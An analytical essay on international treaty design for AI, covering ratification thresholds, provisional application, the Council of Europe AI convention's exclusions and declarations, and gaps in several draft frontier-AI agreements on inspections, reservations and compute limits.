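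Requiring ratification by named states works well when the list is short. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty needed only the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States to ratify, and it entered into force about two months after they signed it in August 1963. The Antarctic Treaty needed all twelve of its original signatories and took eighteen months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty named 44 states and has still not entered into force. These treaties differ in other ways, but every extra name adds a government that can block the agreement. A short list can also leave out important states. France and China never joined the 1963 treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere.

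The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, decided not to ratify. The protocol then could not reach the threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent, and it did not take effect until 2005.

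Suppose 40 states negotiate an AI agreement. State A has 50 per cent of the world's advanced chips, B has 20, C has 10, D has 8, E has 7 and F has 5. The other 34 have almost none. The table shows what happens if one state stays out and the rest ratify.

| State that stays out | Any 20 ratifications | All of A to F | States with 60 per cent of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In force, with half the chips outside | Blocked | Blocked |
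| B | In force, with a fifth outside | Blocked | In force, with a fifth outside |
| F | In force, with a twentieth outside | Blocked | In force, with a twentieth outside |

The number rule can leave the agreement covering even fewer chips, because 20 states with almost none could bring it into force by themselves. Requiring all six named states to ratify lets F, which holds 5 per cent of the chips, block the agreement for everyone else.

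Under a share rule, a state can block the agreement alone if its share is greater than 100 per cent minus the threshold. At a threshold of 60 per cent only A can do this, but above 80 per cent B can too. Drafters could remove A's veto by lowering the threshold to 50 per cent, but the agreement could then enter into force with half the world's chips outside it. No threshold can both remove A's veto and ensure that A takes part, because A's large share gives it the veto and also makes its participation necessary.

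A better approach is to let different duties start at different times. Declarations, record-keeping and inspections are useful even with partial membership, so they could begin after ten ratifications. The limits on training could wait until states with, say, 75 per cent of the chips had ratified. In the example, the limits would still require A's ratification, but A could no longer prevent the agency from hiring staff and gaining experience in the meantime.

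Measuring each state's share of chips would be harder than measuring shares of emissions was for Kyoto, whose parties used published figures from a past year. Governments may hide military chips, and a company in one country may own data centres in another. The agreement should assign each state a share in an annex, based on where the chips are, and set a date for revising the shares. Otherwise a state could delay the agreement's entry into force by disputing the figures.

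### Alternatives to waiting

Provisional application is the fastest way to get inspectors into a country. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and said it would apply the convention at once. The first inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria. Syria was under threat of American airstrikes at the time, so other states may not move as quickly.

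A state can easily stop applying a treaty provisionally, as Iran showed. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investors in energy, dealt with this by making some duties outlast provisional application. Russia signed it, applied it provisionally and announced in 2009 that it would not become a party, but investments made before then kept their protection for another twenty years. But the treaty required provisional application only as far as a state's constitution and laws allowed, and Russia spent years in litigation arguing that its laws did not allow it.

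An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The President can make one under his own powers or under a law passed by simple majorities in both houses, which is how the United States approved the 1972 interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. American law requires either a treaty or authority from Congress for militarily significant arms limits, so a President acting alone could probably not accept a cap on military AI. An agreement made by the President alone is also easy to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

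A political commitment creates no legal duty, though states may still keep it. The American moratorium on nuclear tests has held since 1992. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, also a political commitment, gave inspectors five years of access under the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran reduced its own cooperation in stages. Iran was not due to seek ratification of the protocol until 2023, after that access had ended. Drafters who accept a political commitment as a first step should schedule ratification of the inspection rules early.

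For an AI agreement, provisional application of the inspection rules is the strongest of the three, provided that states cannot end it overnight. A clause might read:

> From the date of signature, each signatory shall declare its advanced chips, keep the operating records of its data centres and admit the Agency's inspectors. Before ratifying, it may end these duties only by giving the depositary six months' written notice. Records made before the notice expires remain open to inspection for five years.

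If signing the treaty allowed inspectors to start work, some governments would have to consult their parliaments first and would sign later. That delay is acceptable because inspections would not have to wait for ratification. Private data centres are a harder problem, because in many countries a government cannot make companies open their buildings without legislation, which signing the treaty would not provide. States should therefore pass that legislation before they sign.

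## The Council of Europe's AI convention and what its signatories have accepted

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first treaty written to bind states on AI. Its foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that AI activities, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit computing power or require anyone to count chips. Its joining clauses are still a good test for an assessor, because several of them let a state accept less than the whole treaty.

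### Who has joined

The depositary is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. A copy of the record in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The ratification is the European Union's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. The signatories are the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe, and five states from outside it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately.

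The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the database copy was made, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Until it does, the EU is bound only by the interim duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose.

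Unofficial pages are unreliable on the convention's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented to the EU's "signature" by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had already signed in September 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification.

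Official copies can also lag behind events. Overheid.nl's change log shows that the Dutch database added the EU's ratification on 3 June 2026 and the EU's declarations a week later, so for that week it listed the ratification without the declarations.

### The clauses that let a party accept less

| Clause | What a party can leave out | Must it make a statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1)(b), private companies not acting for the state | The convention's detailed duties, if it takes other appropriate measures | Yes |
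| Article 3(2), national security | Activities related to protecting its national security interests | No |
| Article 3(3), research | Work on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No |
| Article 3(4), national defence | All matters relating to defence | No |
| Article 32, territory | Territories that it does not name | Yes |
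| Article 33, federal states | Some duties that fall to its provinces or constituent states | Yes, as a reservation |

Article 34 forbids every reservation except the one for federal states, which makes the treaty look stricter than it is. The exclusions for security, research and defence are in the article on scope, so a party can use them without telling the depositary. The United States, for example, could ratify without making any statement about security and still keep its intelligence agencies' AI systems outside the treaty.

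The convention does not name anyone to decide whether an activity relates to national security, so each party will judge that for itself, at least at first. An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), which is meant to aid understanding but is not an authoritative interpretation, sets out some limits on the exclusion. A system used for both security and other purposes is still covered by the convention for the other purposes. Ordinary police work is also covered unless national security is at stake. The exclusion applies whoever does the work, so it can extend to a private contractor. Security activities must also comply with international law, including human rights law.

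According to the same report, the territorial clause lets a party exclude part of its territory only for a valid reason, such as a different legal system there. Ukraine has excluded the land under Russian occupation, where it cannot enforce the convention. A party could probably also exclude an overseas territory with its own laws. In an agreement with inspections, a government could use such a clause to keep inspectors out of data centres there.

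The federal clause always binds the central government, which must also recommend the convention to its provinces or states and encourage them to act. No country had made the federal reservation by October 2026, but the United States, Canada and Switzerland could still make it when they ratify. The clause would be risky for inspections if a province controlled access to buildings, because the central government would only have to encourage the province to admit the inspectors.

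### Three declarations on private companies

Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to address the risks from private companies' AI activities, either by applying the principles and duties in Chapters II to VI to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Because the treaty offers both options and requires each party to choose, this declaration is not a reservation, although the Dutch database's log labels it as one.

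Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had declared a choice by October 2026. The table shows what the convention, once binding on them, would require each to do if a private employer there used an AI system to reject job applicants.

| | Declaration | Duty concerning the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, on signing in 2024 | Applies Chapters II to VI to private companies | Measures on transparency, equality and risk management, and a way for applicants to complain to a national authority |
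| Ukraine, on signing in 2025 | Will take other appropriate measures | Measures that address the risk, which Ukraine has not specified |
| European Union, on ratifying in 2026 | Applies Chapters II to VI through its AI Act | The AI Act's rules on high-risk recruitment systems, and any other EU law that applies |

Norway made the broadest commitment. It did not tie its duties to any existing law, so if Norwegian law left a gap, Norway would have to fill it.

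The EU's commitment is more specific but narrower. It covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there, so a company that built a system in Europe only for export might fall outside it. In its proposal for the ratification decision, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission says the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. If EU legislators weakened the Act, the protection against private companies could weaken too. Other parties could argue that the EU promised to apply the convention's principles and named the Act only as its means of doing so.

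Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the treaty's wording and gives the other parties very little information. According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can be administrative or voluntary, so a government might rely on a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart, because the convention also leaves parties a wide choice of measures under the first. The declarations would still matter in a dispute, because another party could ask Norway whether the rejected applicants had anywhere to complain but could ask Ukraine only whether its measures were appropriate.

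A party can change its declaration at any time. Norway could ratify, apply the full duties to companies for a year and then switch to Ukraine's option. The drafters expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but nothing in the text prevents a party from reducing its duties. An inspection agreement should let a party amend such a declaration only to accept more duties.

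### Reports, disputes and complaints

The convention has no international inspectors. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done about AI used by public authorities and private companies. The party need not describe systems it has excluded on security grounds.

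The conference can discuss problems, including the effects of declarations, and make non-binding recommendations. It sets the format of the reports under rules of procedure that it must adopt by consensus, so a government that wanted vague reports could hold out for them. The convention sets no timetable for the conference's meetings.

Parties to a dispute must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They can take the matter to the conference if they all agree, but the conference cannot impose a settlement. No party can take another to court under this convention without the other's consent, so there is no compulsory dispute procedure for a state to opt out of.

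The convention gives individuals no international complaint procedure. Article 14 requires each party to give people an effective way to complain to the "competent authorities", which are national. Each party must also set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, but the explanatory report allows that body to be part of a government department.

People in the Council of Europe's member states can still take human rights complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. According to Stoyanova, the Court regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI convention may influence its judgments. That route would not help someone with a complaint against the United States, Canada or Japan.

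Parties could add inspections later, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A separate protocol would avoid that veto.

### Who wanted the exclusions

The first draft, of June 2022, applied to both public and private actors. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the draft covered only the public sector, but Stoyanova quotes the article that covers both. A new draft in July 2023 no longer regulated companies directly. It also removed several specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision.

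Shortly before the last round of talks in March 2024, De Capitani reported in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* that the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the convention to cover only public authorities and to exclude national security and defence. The EU wanted to include companies. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024) names the same five states as wanting to exclude companies.

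These accounts are plausible but hard to confirm, because the negotiators' positions are confidential. De Capitani, a critic of the text, relies on press reports. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the committee's secretariat told her they were not public. The British position is a little better documented. Statewatch obtained comments that governments had sent by September 2022, and the British ones, unlike several others, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector.

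The defence exclusion takes its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's work, so the convention would probably have contained the exclusion whatever the five states wanted.

Campaigners objected to both exclusions, warning in an open letter that a treaty with these gaps would give "little meaningful protection" to people subject to powerful AI systems. In 2023 civil society groups had proposed removing any mention of national security from the text, or treating it only as a ground for restrictions on rights that were clearly provided for in law, necessary and proportionate. The final text keeps the national security exclusion but leaves states bound by their other human rights treaties, many of which impose similar tests.

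The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, approved the draft unanimously in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. It regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally. It also asked member states to accept the full duties for private actors when they ratified, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In their declarations, Norway accepts the full duties and the EU largely does, but Ukraine does not.

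In a statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Council of Europe said the choice of two options was necessary because legal systems differ around the world. The Global Governance Institute said the compromise was needed to keep the United States, Canada and Japan involved.

This defence has some support. De Capitani had doubted that the United States and Canada would sign a treaty that covered companies, even with an opt-out, but all five states he named have signed. Nobody can know whether they would have signed a stricter text. None of them has ratified, and the Global Governance Institute doubted from the start that the US Senate would approve the convention. The concessions have therefore won signatures from these states but no binding commitments, and every other party can use the same exclusions.

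### The same clauses applied to a training run

If a company trains a frontier model and keeps it private, Article 3(3) exempts the work from the convention unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the company is building the model for the defence ministry, Article 3(4) excludes the work completely. Once the company releases the model to the public, the government must address its risks, perhaps through voluntary measures.

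Much of this is reasonable for a human rights treaty, since a model that nobody uses does not make decisions about people, such as rejecting job applicants. But in an agreement that limited training runs, the research exclusion would exempt the activity that inspectors were supposed to check.

The convention is weak evidence of whether governments would accept such inspections. Its parties agree to regulate AI mainly for the benefit of the people AI affects, so it lacks the reciprocity that might persuade rivals to open their data centres to each other. China and the United States are the countries whose acceptance would matter most, and China took no part in the negotiations.

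The convention's ban on reservations does little to secure full acceptance, because its scope article already exempts most of what a reluctant government would want to exclude. Drafters of an inspection agreement should avoid this by making the agreement apply from the first day of training, whether or not the developer plans a release. If they have to accept a security exclusion, they should require each party to declare the sites the exclusion covers and the computing power at each, so that the other parties at least know how much computing power they cannot check.

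## Testing draft frontier AI agreements clause by clause

By early October 2026, governments had announced talks and voluntary promises on frontier AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Press accounts of the summit do not describe any negotiations on a binding text.

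On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An assessor should not treat it as US acceptance of inspections, because it gives no other government a right to enter an American data centre.

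Draft treaties with inspection clauses have come from researchers instead.

### Four drafts and their joining clauses

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. The text is short and leaves inspections to later negotiations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It has published two versions of a longer draft. One is a web text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is an appendix to the November 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

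The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would instead set up a joint project, led by the United States, to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations.

| | Miotti | Web text | 2025 paper | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
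| Reservations | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Signature and ratification | Both required, unless a state accedes | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Who approves an inspection of a suspected site | Left to later talks | Majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of a council that starts with the United States and China | No procedure |
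| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Council | Council | No procedure |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its larger chip clusters | The same | No rule |

None of these is a finished treaty. The web text comes with a warning that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law, and Forethought calls its note work in progress. But both organisations want a text ready in case political opinion changes suddenly, and negotiators in a hurry might then copy a draft without fixing its gaps.

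### A missing ratification

None of the fifteen articles in the 2025 paper specifies how a state signs or ratifies, or who keeps the record. Yet several duties depend on the date the agreement enters into force. Each party has 120 days from that date to declare its larger chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. The date also determines which existing models face a stricter limit on further training.

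When a treaty has no rule on entry into force, by default every state that negotiated it must consent to be bound before it takes effect. This would work if only the United States and China negotiated the agreement. If 40 states did, any one of them could block it, much as states whose ratification is required have blocked the test ban treaty.

The paper also changes much of the web text's legal language. In the ban on developing superintelligence, it replaces "Each Party to this Treaty shall not develop" with "Each Party to this Agreement does not develop". Treaties in English normally use "shall" for duties, so a government could cite the change, together with the missing ratification clause, as evidence that it had made only a political commitment.

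Miotti's rule has the opposite problem, because two states with no advanced chips could bring his treaty into force. One advantage, perhaps accidental, is that the low threshold would soon end the period in which a government could sign for the publicity and put off ratification. States can sign only until the treaty enters into force, and after that they must accede.

Both versions of the institute's draft give states a strong reason to join, because only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In the paper's version, sales of AI chips to non-parties also face a presumption of denial. These rules work only if everyone knows who is a party. If a treaty does not mention ratification, a state might claim that its signature made it a party when it wanted to buy chips, then tell inspectors that it still needed its parliament's approval.

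Forethought deliberately allows partial acceptance. A country that stays outside the project can still be "in good standing" if it has "verifiably" not tried to train models above the limit without permission and has not attacked members. Countries in good standing receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in products developed by AI. The draft includes no method for verifying this conduct. A government could receive most of the benefits without ratifying anything or admitting inspectors.

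Taiwan might be unable to ratify, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, by the 2025 paper's estimate. The paper suggests a separate arrangement, like the agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors. An assessor would have to look for that arrangement, because Taiwan might never appear in the depositary's list.

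### A reservation to site access

A state that joined Miotti's treaty would have little reason to make a reservation about inspectors. Article V requires the state to report where it has large concentrations of advanced chips, but the state only has to negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators in. If the state excluded the duty to negotiate, the other parties would lose no existing right of access. A reservation to the reporting duty would do more harm, because the other parties would then have no official list of the state's sites.

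Forethought's draft also grants almost no access that a member could exclude. A member that asks for permission to train above the limit must accept oversight of that training run, but nobody has the right to look for runs that members have not reported.

The institute's drafts are much more exposed. In the paper's version, parties accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and must open suspected sites within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. According to the preamble, the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". A reservation refusing all inspectors would therefore probably conflict with the agreement's object and purpose and be invalid.

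Even so, because there is no reservations clause, the state could claim that without its reservation it had never become a party. It might then avoid the exit rules, which are by far the strictest in these drafts. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

A narrower reservation for military data centres would be harder to call invalid, because the draft already allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites. Other governments could object, but the reserving state could say it was only using an idea already in the text.

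Governments may be even more likely to make a reservation to Article XII, on "Protective Actions". The article allows a party to sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities, as a last resort, if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The other parties agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A state could exclude this promise and still admit every inspector, so the reservation would weaken deterrence but have almost no effect on verification.

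A ban on reservations would force such a state to accept Article XII or stay out. Drafters could avoid this by removing the article. The paper says an agreement might leave such actions implicit, as similar agreements often do. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they have under the UN Charter.

The amendment rules could also deter states from joining. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, every party must accept an amendment, unless the council recommends it, in which case it passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. In the paper's version, amendments take effect once the council agrees. The United States and China could therefore change every other member's duties by themselves, which would give parliaments elsewhere good reason to refuse to ratify or to attach a reservation.

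### Who can stop an inspection

In the web text, eight of the council's fifteen members can approve an inspection of a suspected site. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. In the 2025 paper, the council must agree by consensus, and the accused state does not have to abstain. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory without making a reservation. Each state that later joined the council would gain the same power.

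The veto matters mainly for undeclared sites, because continuous monitoring at declared ones needs no council vote.

The paper defends this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects the dominance of the United States and China in AI, and that each of them would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and everything that the agreement's technical body collects. A veto would also make the other side more suspicious. If the United States had satellite images of an unexplained data centre and China vetoed a visit, for example, Washington could act on its suspicion.

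Plausibly, neither government would join on other terms. But the duties would then be unequal, because the two leading AI powers could inspect everyone else's suspected sites while refusing inspections of their own.

Both versions also let the inspected state approve the members of the inspection team. The draft sets a 24-hour deadline for access but no deadline for agreeing on the team, so a government could keep rejecting names while claiming to cooperate. The agreement's technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors. These lists would help if states had to accept a minimum number of inspectors in advance and could not withdraw their approval after an inspection was requested.

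Inspectors can make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country. If intelligence agencies suspected 300 buildings in a large country, checking them all would take 15 years. Under the web text, a majority of the council can raise the limit, but the paper requires consensus, so the United States and China could each keep the limit in place for visits to their own territory.

In the institute's drafts, refusing the dispute procedure would do less damage than refusing inspectors, because a state that excluded the procedure in Article XI would still have to admit inspectors under Articles VII and X. Article XI requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

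The draft treats mistreatment of whistleblowers as a violation, which goes to the council under Article XI. If a state refused Article XI, it could jail an engineer for talking to inspectors, and the council would have no agreed way to respond. Drafters should put the remedy in the article that protects whistleblowers.

Miotti's treaty has no set dispute procedure for a party to refuse, because the parties choose their own peaceful means of settling a dispute. In Forethought's draft, enforcement decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Equity determines votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent of it, so nobody could enforce the agreement against the United States. The other eight founding members would have 15 per cent between them, just enough to reach two-thirds with the United States.

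The American share of the votes could rise further, because companies can buy part of the remaining equity but their shares carry no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent on offer and the total excluded those shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. In Forethought's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard.

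### Lighter monitoring of sensitive data centres

The 2025 paper does not exclude military or intelligence data centres from verification, but Article VII allows the methods to vary by site, depending on how likely a site is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". According to the accompanying notes, inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was using the site for dangerous AI work.

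This is much better than the American exclusion in nuclear safeguards, which lets the United States shut inspectors out. It also deals with a real problem, because armies run large computers for many purposes unrelated to AI.

The paper warns that current technology probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass remote monitoring. Citing a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, it projects that secure monitoring features for chips will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, according to the paper, verification would probably require people on site or chips that are switched off. Lighter monitoring would therefore rely most on machines at the sites where a government is most able and motivated to tamper with them.

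The two criteria can also conflict. A military site that trains large models is very likely to run AI, which calls for strict monitoring, but it is also very sensitive, which calls for lighter monitoring. The draft does not say which criterion takes priority.

Article VII has a strong fallback for cases where the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance. The operator must then switch the AI hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off. But every council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could use its veto to keep a Pentagon data centre running, and China could do the same for one of its own.

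Some sensitive sites could meet the rules without showing inspectors their data. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could install slow network cables and check that they stayed in place. Intelligence analysts could then use the chips to run a model that answers their questions, but the chips could not easily train a large model together. This would stop working if researchers found ways to train over slow connections, so the draft restricts research on such methods.

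### How fast an excluded data centre could break the limit

The harm from a security exclusion depends largely on how many chips it covers. The time needed to reach a training limit is:

*time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)*

The draft puts the maximum speed of an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second. Assuming a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice (its utilisation), 16 chips would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 158 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations.

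| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation | 2025 paper's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 292 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Under 3 hours |

The paper's times are shorter because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that roughly doubles a chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, leaving 16 chips unmonitored is a small risk, but leaving out a facility with 10,000 chips is a serious one.

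The draft's deadlines are also too long for a facility of that size. If another party complained on the day a prohibited run began, the accused state would have five days to explain itself, and in that time 10,000 chips could perform 1.7 times the permitted number of operations. A party can skip the complaint and request an inspection at once, but the chips could still perform about a third of the permitted number in the 24 hours allowed for access.

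The same formula can cap the number of chips a state may exclude from inspection. If the parties want at least a year to notice that something is wrong, a state could exclude only about 80 H100s in total, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. Few armed forces would find so small an exclusion useful. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher, so the equivalent cap would be 80,000 chips, and a 10,000-chip facility would need eight years to reach the limit. An exclusion that would undermine one agreement could therefore be tolerable in another, although the higher limit also permits far more capable models.

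The wording of the limit can also create an exclusion. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, which use a more precise number format than most AI training uses today. A developer could argue that its 16-bit operations did not count, and its government could accept that argument without entering a reservation. The institute's draft prevents this by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

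### Does one exclusion defeat the agreement?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the strongest reason to answer yes. It writes in its notes to Article I that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If that is right, a single large uninspected site in a capable country could make every other inspection pointless. Rivals would know this and might refuse to respect the limit themselves.

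The calculation only partly supports this argument, because a facility could break the limit without building superintelligence. The 2025 paper deliberately sets the limit below the level at which models built with current methods are expected to be dangerous. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that companies and individuals already use, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. An excluded facility with 10,000 chips could perform that many in nine days without creating anything new.

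The exclusion becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. In a year, the same facility could perform about 125 times as many operations as the limit allows, and better training methods would get more out of each one. An exclusion of a few weeks might be survivable, but a permanent one for a site this size would not be.

The institute also relies on overlapping methods to catch what any one of them misses. Its paper lists eleven ways to locate chips and rates seven of them as very useful for international checks on a cluster of 10,000 chips. These include sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) similarly describes six largely independent layers of verification, some built into chips or attached to them and others that depend on people. It also says that much of the technology still needs building and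 testing.

Overlapping verification methods can make a prohibited run harder to hide. If five independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing the run, the chance that it goes undetected is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If an exclusion removes three of them, that chance rises to 36 per cent.

An exclusion removes a whole group of verification methods at once. Satellites and sales records can show that a building contains 10,000 chips, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The paper's methods for determining this are mainly inspectors, cameras, sensors near the chips and repeated computations, all of which require access. A state that shuts inspectors out can therefore hide little about where its chips are but nearly everything about what they do. The main exception is whatever whistleblowers reveal.

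Overlapping methods therefore help more when a site is hidden than when inspectors know of it but are barred from entering. Even for finding chips, these methods have limits. The paper estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult to find.

Forethought argues for wider participation, even on weaker terms. Countries in good standing would get money and access to AI for staying below the training limit, which would give them a reason to follow minimal safety standards without joining. The institute makes a smaller concession of the same kind in saying that lighter monitoring of sensitive sites would make its agreement easier to accept.

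This argument is strongest for countries that matter because of what they make. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the Dutch government excluded a small military computer but let inspectors monitor every machine ASML sold, the agreement would gain far more than it lost. The argument is much weaker for the United States and China, which have enough chips to break the limit in hours.

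Drafters should therefore judge an exclusion by the computing power it covers and by what the state offers in return. For the countries with the most chips, any exclusion large enough to be useful to their armed forces would probably defeat a limit of 10²⁴. For most others, a small exclusion with a fixed ceiling would be a reasonable concession in return for their membership.

### Wording for the missing clauses

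The following wording is only an illustration. It uses the article numbers and council of the 2025 paper, and the figures would need negotiation.

> 1. **Joining.** States may sign this Agreement until it enters into force and may accede afterwards. A signatory becomes a Party only by ratifying. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary.
> 2. **Entry into force.** This Agreement enters into force 30 days after both the United States and China have ratified it. It binds each later Party 30 days after that Party deposits its instrument.
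> 3. **Reservations.** No state may make a reservation to this Agreement or its annexes. A state that makes one accepts that the reservation has no effect, that this Agreement binds it in full, and that it may leave only under Article XV.
> 4. **Council votes.** A Council member may not vote on an inspection of a site under its own jurisdiction or control.
> 5. **Inspectors.** On joining, each Party shall accept at least 100 inspectors from the Technical Body's list. It may not reject any of them after another Party has requested an inspection.
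> 6. **Sensitive facilities.** A Party may request lighter monitoring at a facility it names. The operator shall keep the facility's AI chips switched off until the Technical Body certifies that it can detect any prohibited training there. The Party may not veto the Technical Body's decision.
> 7. **Disputes.** On joining, a Party may refuse the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It may not refuse any procedure in Articles VII, X or XI.

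Paragraph 2 lets either the United States or China block the agreement from entering into force, but the limits would achieve little if either country stayed out. States that want inspections to begin sooner could apply the inspection articles provisionally.

The US Senate would probably resist paragraph 3, since it has said that it should not approve treaties that prohibit reservations. The paragraph would still be worth pressing for, because a government that joined on these terms would find it much harder to avoid giving the twelve months' notice and surrendering its chips by claiming later that its reservation was a condition of its consent.

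Paragraph 4 is the hardest to negotiate. While the council has only two members, the paragraph would let China send inspectors to a suspected site in the United States without US consent, and let the United States do the same in China. The limit of 20 visits a year would restrict abuse, and each side would know that the other could respond with its own inspections. If neither government accepted this, a weaker rule could let them keep the veto but require them to explain each use to every party within 24 hours.

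Paragraph 6 puts the burden of proof on the state that wants secrecy. An army could keep its computers running by fitting slow network cables or moving its AI chips to an ordinary monitored site. The army would probably complain that the technical body had power over its operations, so negotiators might have to exempt a small number of chips, up to a ceiling such as the 80 calculated above.

Miotti's and Forethought's drafts would need an inspection article before paragraphs 4 to 6 could have any effect.
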